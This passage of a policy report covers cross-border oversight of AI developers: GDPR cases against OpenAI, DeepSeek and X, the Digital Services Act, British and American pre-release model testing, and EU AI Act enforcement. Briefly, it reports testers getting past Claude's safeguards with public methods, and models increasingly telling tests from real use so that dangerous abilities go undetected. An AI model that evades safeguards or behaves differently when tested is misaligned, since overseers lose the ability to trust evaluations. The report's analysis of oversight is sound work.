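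The EDPB notes in *Cooperation between authorities* that the authorities agree "in the vast majority of cases". Many of those cases are minor, so this is weak evidence of how the authorities treat large companies. Ireland's more recent draft decisions are better evidence. No other authority objected to its fines of €310 million for LinkedIn and €251 million for Meta in 2024, or to its TikTok fine in 2025.

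Ireland also has a legal reason to be slow, because a company can get a decision overturned if the authority did not give it a proper hearing. The European Commission (2023) acknowledged that national rules on hearings differed and that these differences left joint decisions open to challenge. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that in 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon even though it confirmed that the company had broken the law.

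None of this explains why Ireland so often first proposed a fine several times lower than its peers thought right. The other authorities could correct the amounts and did, which host supervisors in a banking college cannot do. But the authorities had much less power to make Ireland produce a draft decision sooner.

### Italy, ChatGPT and the Irish office

OpenAI had no office in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it had no lead authority and any national authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the fault. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy.

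OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy and began to negotiate. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban in return for a list of changes, and service resumed at the end of the month. The changes included a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training. Italy obtained these changes in less than a month, although OpenAI had no staff or assets there.

The fine took much longer. The Garante formally accused OpenAI on 26 January 2024. Its decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024), fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach, had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and had no system for checking users' ages. According to ThePrint, OpenAI objected that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during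 the period, which would put that revenue at about €800,000.

OpenAI set up OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault and six days before the ban. On 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Italian accusation, the Irish authority formally recognised this company as OpenAI's establishment in the EU, and so became OpenAI's lead authority. The Garante sent Ireland the part of the case about continuing breaches and kept the part about breaches it considered complete before 15 February.

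In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge, Damiana Colla, ruled on 18 March 2026 that the Garante should have handed over the whole case, and annulled both the fine and the campaign. She relied on a 2019 Board opinion, under which a company that sets up its main or only EU establishment during a case benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the authority must transfer the case unless it has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches. The judge answered that a court would then have to examine the breaches before it could tell who had the power to examine them. She also noted that other authorities with inquiries into OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

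The judgment did not address whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge treated OpenAI Ireland as a single establishment, a type of company that the Board had left out of the opinion it issued two days before Ireland recognised OpenAI Ireland. The ruling did not consider where OpenAI made its decisions about data, although the Board had justified having a lead authority by its closeness to the decision-makers.

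Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take them up, since "The case file is not extinguished; it merely changes hands." *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary, argues that Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's Irish office, so Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the office existed. In that case, nobody could penalise OpenAI for how it launched ChatGPT.

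The wording of the GDPR supports the pessimists. A lead authority is responsible for "cross-border processing", which the law defines as processing in the context of the activities of a company's establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so the launch hardly fits the definition. The judge did not show that Ireland could take over the completed breaches, though her concern for certainty is reasonable, because a company should not face several authorities that all believe they are in charge. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules on this, or Ireland decides the case, a new company has good reason to launch first and open its European office soon afterwards.

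The Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The 2023 block achieved more than the fine and did not require a finding of guilt.

### DeepSeek, with no office and no lead

Italy acted even faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular in Europe in January 2025. The Garante sent questions to the Chinese companies behind it on 28 January. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante banned them from using Italians' data, with immediate effect.

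Italy's ban on DeepSeek worked differently from its ban on ChatGPT, because DeepSeek had little to negotiate for. OpenAI wanted to sell subscriptions in Italy and made changes so it could return. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the company had published the weights of its main model, so Italians could still use copies of it without sending data to China. The ban therefore addressed a real privacy problem, the storage of Italians' conversations on Chinese servers, but had no effect on the model.

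A dozen European authorities have opened inquiries into DeepSeek, with no lead authority among them. Separate inquiries are expensive and may produce a dozen different answers, but no single slow authority can hold up the rest. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner tried another approach and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the two American companies to decide whether Germans could download it.

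*Establish, Then Escape?* points out that the Rome ruling could let DeepSeek avoid fines by opening an office in one EU country. If it gained recognition there a month before one of the twelve authorities issued a fine, that fine and all the pending ones would be invalid. The country with the new office might then have no power over what DeepSeek had done before. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek plans this, but a small subsidiary would cost far less than the fines that a dozen authorities could impose.

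Italy has meanwhile continued to pursue AI companies. It fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

### Ireland and Grok

The Grok case shows what a lead authority can do when a company does have an office within reach. Grok is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X, formerly Twitter. An Irish company is responsible for the data of X's European users. In the summer of 2024 X was training Grok on their public posts, and many of them did not know. That August the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop this, the first time it had used its emergency power to do so. X agreed within days to suspend the practice. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the court case ended without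 a fine.

In April 2025 the Irish authority announced a new inquiry into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* suggests that xAI's purchase of X may have prompted the inquiry. The authority had taken weeks to stop the practice in 2024, and now had to find out whether the company had followed the law since. A court undertaking covered one set of posts, but the authority could learn little from it about what engineers in California were doing with the rest.

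In January 2026 Grok began altering photographs at X users' request so that the people in them appeared undressed, and researchers said some of the images appeared to show children, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. X introduced some restrictions, which did not satisfy European officials. The Data Protection Commission (2026) notified the company of another inquiry on 16 February. Such images can spread within hours, so the inquiry could at best establish responsibility for harm that had already happened.

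The Irish authority has had more influence when a company asked its opinion before a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU release of Bard, its chatbot at the time, after the authority said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google released it a month later, with changes. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI models on Europeans' posts at the authority's request, and did not resume it for almost a year. Both companies held back a product in 30 countries without any formal decision by the authority. Host authorities outside the EU rarely get such advance notice, and the invented country in the Larch example got none.

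This influence applies only when the company wants to launch in the EU and the subject is personal data. The Irish authority could ask Google how Bard used people's conversations, but it had no mandate to ask whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. A company could meet every GDPR requirement with a model that was dangerous in this way.

### Deadlines for cross-border cases

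The EU has made two reforms. One is a regulation on cross-border procedure that keeps the one-stop-shop and is meant to make it faster. The Commission proposed it in July 2023, the EU adopted it in late 2025, and it applies from April 2027.

The new regulation gives a lead authority 15 months to complete an ordinary investigation, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. It also sets common rules on when companies and complainants have a right to a hearing, which should make decisions harder to overturn. An authority that receives a complaint must first reach a preliminary conclusion about whether the case is cross-border and which authority probably leads, according to the text published by EUR-Lex.

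The limits would have helped in some of Ireland's past cases but not all. In the Facebook advertising case, the authority took more than three years to produce a draft, longer than the 27 months allowed for a complex case. The WhatsApp draft took 24 months and would have met that deadline. The regulation also keeps the lead authority and the test for choosing it, so companies still have an incentive to choose which country's authority oversees them.

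### The Digital Services Act moves the largest platforms to Brussels

The other fix moves supervision of the largest companies away from national authorities. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, covers illegal and harmful content on online services. For most services it keeps a version of the one-stop-shop. A company is supervised by the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, which here means the head office or registered office that handles its main financial functions and operational control. A service with no EU office must appoint a legal representative, and the representative's country then supervises it. If the company appoints nobody, any EU country may act.

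The European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It alone enforces their heaviest duties, which are to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, so the member state a company has chosen for its headquarters no longer affects who enforces them. The Commission can demand data, inspect premises and fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The companies pay for this supervision through an annual fee. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and the rules began to apply to them that August.

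National authorities still do much of the remaining work. In Ireland it went to a separate media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was working through about 400 complaints when Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reviewed the act's first year. Several countries passed the necessary laws late, and regulators were short of staff.

The Commission got its quickest result from TikTok. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, saying TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days. The case ended after 105 days, in August, when TikTok made a binding commitment not to bring the rewards back in the EU.

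Contested cases have been slower. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine under the act, of €120 million, in December 2025. It found that X had misled users about its verified accounts, kept an inadequate public database of advertisements, and obstructed researchers' access to data. The case took almost exactly as long as Ireland had taken to draft its WhatsApp decision, but the Commission did not then need other authorities to agree. American officials, who were already pressing the EU in trade talks to weaken its digital rules, denounced the fine.

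The Commission is also a political body, which data-protection authorities are not meant to be. It opened a case against TikTok less than two weeks after Romania's constitutional court annulled the country's 2024 presidential election over suspected manipulation of the online campaign. The Centre for Future Generations says public anger prompted the investigation. A regulator that responds to public anger can move quickly after a large enough scandal, but it may also hesitate when an important trading partner objects. Ireland faces similar pressure because the companies it supervises employ many people there.

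European regulators opened two investigations into images made with Grok. The Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, and Ireland opened the other under the GDPR three weeks later, as Digital Watch's *Ireland's DPC opens data privacy probe into X's Grok* reports. The Commission could investigate Grok because it was part of X, which the Commission had already designated under the Act, and could ask whether X had assessed the risks before adding image editing. Ireland could ask whether X had a legal basis for using the photographs. The EU chose central supervision from the start for general-purpose AI models, whatever product they appear in, and gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive powers over them.

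## 2023 to 2025: Governments test foreign AI models by agreement

While the EU was writing binding rules for general-purpose AI, Britain tried to oversee the same companies without a law. Google DeepMind was based there, and nearly every other leading developer had a presence in the country. The government asked the companies to let its own officials test their strongest models before release.

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to let a government task force test its new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His staff had negotiated that wording but not the details, and were still trying to work out what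 it meant.

The government first asked for the models' weights, which would have let officials study a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and if one government got them, others would ask. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have asked for the weights.

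Testing on a company's own computers let the company watch. Some researchers worried that developers who saw the tests could adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to give detailed advice on one could do the same for the other.

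### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced early access to models for governments but gave few details. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed on a written statement, which the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reproduces. In it, no company promises to hand over a model before release. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after deployment. They would plan to share the results with other countries where a model will be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Those countries remained responsible for protecting their own citizens.

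This division of work between home and host resembles the one in the Basel Concordat of 1975, but in 1975 the home countries already had bank supervisors with legal powers. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and the United States set up its own at about the same time, but neither could order a developer to do anything. The UK government presented the statement as a move away from leaving safety decisions solely to the companies. Britain went beyond the role the statement gave it, since most of the models it wanted to test came from California.

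Companies made more detailed promises at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most of the leading American developers signed, as did Zhipu.ai of China, Mistral AI of France, and companies from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds.

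*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. Companies would consider home governments' tests and seek their views on thresholds, in both cases "as appropriate". They would also give "trusted actors", including home governments, details too sensitive to publish. The commitments do not mention host governments as such, but a company could choose to treat one as a trusted actor.

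Under the last commitment, companies would explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, pointed out that a company can keep this commitment without allowing any outside assessment. The post also described it as unfortunate that the commitments did not address internal deployment.

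More companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Bengio and colleagues counted twelve that published or updated a framework that year. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own risk management than for holding companies to account, partly because their discretionary wording leaves a regulator little to verify. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Governments that had relied on the Seoul commitments had no legal means of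 enforcing them.

### Slow access in 2024

Britain's early access was also in doubt by the time of the Seoul summit. Four major developers had agreed around the time of Bletchley to open their models to the British institute before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department about this for its article *AI Seoul Summit*, and a spokesperson answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

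The institute, known as UK AISI, gave a more positive account that month, but it fits the same facts. It wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and was seeing "real engagement" from the leading companies. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before launch and found no significant new risks. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Google had shared only a version trained to be harmless, with its safety filters on. Testing that version can show how well the filters work, but a government learns little from it about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

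It is unclear whether the other three companies had broken a promise. The Bletchley statement contained no promise, and the promise of "early or priority" access in the Downing Street agreement had no date.

Access improved that summer. Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, Anthropic gave the institute a near-final version. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart, under an agreement the two had signed in April to make their testing compatible. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, another forum post, argued that the institute had probably received only shallow access, since Anthropic seemed not to have shared its methods for getting past the model's refusals, and that ordinary users with more time might therefore draw out abilities the testers had missed. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' home government thus secured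 formal access to their models 15 months after the British government had first been promised it.

### Two joint tests

The British and American institutes then worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Before each release, both institutes had access to the model for a limited period, ran separate tests, compared methods, and gave the company their initial findings.

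The joint report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes the procedure. Staff first tried their tests on a set of practice tasks, corrected faults in the prompts and software, and then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. It received a task and software tools on an isolated computer and proposed a command. The testers' program ran the command and returned the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the American cybersecurity test of o1, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking puzzles, and a single success counted as solving the puzzle.

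The table shows the main published scores, in per cent, next to the best score among the older models the institutes ran for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking puzzles | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36 | 29 | 36 or 46 | 46 |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
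| UK: software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK: general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The figures come from two summaries by NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US institute: *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The second summary gives o1 a score of 36 on the British hacking tasks, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46. At 36, o1 did worse than the best older model, but at 46 it equalled it, so a foreign official who read only the summary would have got the less worrying result.

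Most of the gaps are small. Claude solved 13 of the 40 puzzles, and the best older model solved 14. The score for o1 has a standard error of about eight percentage points, though o1 solved every puzzle that any older model had solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that none of them could. The institutes concluded that o1 was otherwise about level with its predecessors.

In biology, the American institute found that Claude mostly scored well below human experts on research questions, but beat them on DNA and protein sequences when it could use specialist software. The British institute did not publish its biology results for either model. The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The American testers got past them in most cases with publicly known methods, and the British testers found they could do so routinely.

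The institutes tested an early version of o1 that differed somewhat from the one the public received. It had trouble using tools, which the testers worked around, and it lacked some of the safety measures that OpenAI planned for the public version. A better-tuned version might therefore have scored higher. Aviation regulators had a related problem with the 737 MAX, whose software Boeing changed during flight testing, but the institutes knew that o1 would change and warned their readers.

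Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves whether to release their models. Both joint reports carry a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. Anthropic released Claude although the testers could get past the safeguards they tested. The decision was less reckless because earlier research had found other developers' safeguards similarly weak, and because a company can also limit misuse by other means, such as monitoring accounts. But Anthropic alone decided whether those other means were enough.

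Other host governments had to wait for the results. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) mentioned the tests on the day the model was released, and the institutes published their findings 13 days later. They published their findings on Claude four weeks after its release.

### The British institute in 2026

Both institutes have been renamed since the 2024 tests. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, with a narrower remit centred on security. Fortune (2025) linked the change to the mood of that week's Paris summit, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

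The testers now work with companies on a model's defences before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes tested several successive versions of the system that blocks attempts to bypass the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed it. The strongest published example comes from CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an opinion piece from an American think tank. It reports that the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. If this is right, British officials made a foreign product safer for everyone who used it, without legal power to require the changes.

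By the second half of 2026 the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, compared with 16 in its first year. It had recent agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for access before deployment. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. The institute was the only body outside the United States to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, according to CEPA, and within a week it published a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The EU's cybersecurity agency was left waiting for access to the model.

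CEPA also credits the institute with publishing its methods and findings, which is only partly true. The institute releases Inspect, its testing software, and dozens of its tests for free. A ministry in another country can therefore run many of the British tests on a model it can already use, usually after the model's release. However, the institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* (2024) that they could not publish all their results because these often contained sensitive material.

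The tests may also be getting less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment. In 2023 the British government worried about companies watching its tests, but a model that recognises a test could undermine the results without anyone at the company intending it.

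### The network of institutes

Governments also tried to cooperate through a network. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU declared that they intended to work together on the science of AI safety, possibly by sharing information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate". Six months later, in San Francisco, ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join as separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

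Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise before the founding meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, and did not need early access because Meta had already published the model's weights. The tests covered its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages. NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch (2024) reports that small differences in method could noticeably change the results.

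If two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model, a third country cannot rely on either score without knowing how the testers produced it. The exercise was a pilot for a broader one before the Paris summit. It did not test for dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with weapons, the abilities that led Britain to set up its institute.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The members dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done. The network's work probably changed less than its name, because it had worked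 mainly on testing methods from the start.

In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice for independent organisations that test AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and get a model to perform at its best, and what records to keep. Several institutes published essays alongside the guidance. The French institute advised testers with few resources to ask first what decision their work will inform, and for whom. Singapore's essay discussed testing whole products instead of bare models, which is useful to a host country whose hospitals and banks buy products that local firms have built on foreign models.

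The network does not supervise any company. No member has to tell the others about the condition of OpenAI or Anthropic, as the home supervisor in a banking college would about a bank. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes "a forum that brings together technical expertise", whose work may include sharing results from members' own tests "as appropriate". It gives members no right to confidential company information. If Britain learned something about an unreleased model in 2024, the American institute might hear of it under the agreement between the two, but Kenya, a founding member of the network, had no right to be told.

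Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes of their own, but the network still listed the same ten members in 2026.

### Why other hosts could not copy Britain

The British institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI. That is about £1 a head. Testing a model takes as much work for a small country as for a large one, so a country of twelve million people, like the one in the Larch example, would have to spend £5.50 a head to match that budget.

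Money would not be enough, though. Companies give the institute access partly because it is useful to them. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it can draw on national security knowledge that the companies lack. The companies also have reason to limit how many governments test their models, since every outsider with early access adds work and some risk of a leak. When they refused to hand over the weights in 2023, they were already thinking about which governments would ask next. They might well offer a similar arrangement to a second or third government with good engineers, but probably not to a fiftieth.

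The British government has had to stay on good terms with the companies to keep its access to their models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. Ministers also wanted the same companies to invest in Britain. The Irish data-protection authority had more power when its questions delayed Bard in 2023, because Google knew the authority could open a formal case. The British institute could complain, but a company that withheld a model, or sent it two days before launch, would have broken no law.

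British ministers recognised the weakness, and by late 2024 the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) advised the government to rely on credible foreign regulators where possible while keeping powers for emergencies. In 2026 the institute still could not impose a decision on any company.

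## 2024 to 2026: Laws that reach AI developers abroad

The European Union regulated AI developers by law, whereas Britain had relied on their goodwill. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and since 2 August 2025 the Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them. The European Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

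National authorities enforce most of the Act, which also covers ordinary AI products such as software for screening job applicants. The Commission enforces the part on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a hybrid model.

### What brings a foreign developer into scope

The Act applies to a model's *provider*, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available there in the course of business, even for free. The company's location makes no difference, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A Californian company that sells subscriptions in Spain is a provider, and so is a Chinese company that puts a model's weights online for Spaniards to download.

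The EU AI Act is less clear about a developer that sells only outside the EU when one of its customers builds the model into a product for Europeans. The Future of Life Institute, which runs an online guide to the Act, finds it convincing that the developer is covered, but says this has yet to be confirmed in practice. The Commission took a similar view in its guidelines of July 2025, except that the customer becomes the provider if the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. A booking company with twenty employees could then have to give EU regulators technical documentation for a model whose internal workings it has never seen.

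Every provider must write technical documentation, give the businesses that build on its model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence has only the copyright and training-data duties. The Act uses the term *systemic risk* for dangers that come with the most capable models and could spread across the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

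The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each carry out 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher.

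A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power well before a large training run, so they usually know in advance that they will cross it. If the Larch company had planned to sell in the EU and knew the size of its training run when the run started on 12 January, it would have had to notify the Commission by 26 January. No other law described in this section gives a host government such early notice.

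### The authorised representative

Before placing a model on the EU market, a company based outside the EU must appoint an *authorised representative*, a person or firm inside the EU. Under *Article 54*, the company must empower the representative to check that the company has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and give information on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises models. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the company.

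The representative has no say over training, safeguards or release. The article gives it no right to inspect anything, so it depends on the company for everything it knows. The Act's article on fines for model providers does not cover representatives. The most a representative can do is resign, and it must do so if it has reason to think that the company is breaking the rules. It must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has resigned and why.

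A resignation of this kind would be a strong warning to the AI Office, but it would also leave the office without a local contact just when it needed one. The representative may give the company the benefit of the doubt because the company pays it. Price Waterhouse, BCCI's auditor, was in a similar position, and signed the bank's accounts for another year after reporting false transactions.

The article exempts providers of open-source models unless those models present systemic risk. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so some of them will need a representative only for their largest models. The big American developers may not need one, because a provider established in Ireland, like Anthropic's European subsidiary, does not count as foreign.

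### One supervisor for models

Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust enforcement to the AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Unlike in data protection, a developer therefore cannot choose its supervisor by choosing where to open an office.

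A national authority that needs help with its own work can ask the AI Office to act, for example when it cannot finish investigating a product because it lacks information about the underlying model. A company that has built on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, through a channel that the Commission described in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A scientific panel of independent experts can issue an alert, after which the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

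In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) widened the AI Office's role to include exclusive supervision of most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and of AI within the very large platforms that the Commission already supervises. National authorities keep several sensitive areas, including medical devices, critical infrastructure, banks and the police. They also supervise products that one company builds on another's model. If a clinic's booking assistant were built this way, an EU country's health regulator would supervise the assistant and the AI Office would supervise the underlying model. If a national authority suspects a breach in a product that the AI Office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

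For these products, but not for models as such, the new regulation lets officials inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. An inspector can open files in Dublin, but has to rely on what the company sends from California. The procedure for such cases was still in draft in November, when the Future of Life Institute asked, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

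### Documents, evaluations and withdrawal

Under Article 91, the Commission can start by asking a model's provider for its technical documentation and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of each request and set a deadline. A representative or lawyer can reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is false or incomplete.

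If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts, and the Commission can demand access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, which the companies refused to give Britain in 2023. The wording may be broad enough to include them, but a company would probably go to court before handing them over.

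Under Article 93 the Commission can request that a provider put its documentation in order, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A refusal can lead to a fine. The Commission can also request that the provider reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could therefore in principle have a model withdrawn before it understood the fault, much as aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX. A recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

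If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make them binding and close the matter, much as it did with TikTok under the Digital Services Act.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. If the company behind Larch had a turnover of €6 billion last year, its maximum fine would be €180 million. A start-up with a turnover of €200 million would face a maximum of €15 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is only €6 million. A provider can incur a fine for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model.

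It is unclear whose turnover sets the limit on fines under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. If the Larch company names an Irish subsidiary as its provider, and the subsidiary's own sales are €900 million, a limit of 3 per cent would be €27 million. In data protection cases, the Court of Justice has based the limit on the whole group's turnover because that law refers to an "undertaking", which covers a parent and its subsidiaries together. Article 101 refers only to the provider. The Commission would presumably argue for using the group's turnover, and it should win, since otherwise a company could reduce its fines by reorganising.

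In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and promises more of them, with formal powers in reserve. It first used those powers after the Hugging Face break-in. Talks get quick results from a company that wants to stay on good terms with the Commission, but they are confidential, so outsiders such as a health ministry in Lisbon learn little about them and cannot tell whether a model is any safer.

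### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has promised to focus its oversight of signatories on whether they follow the Code, and to trust them more. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk.

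The chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
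| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

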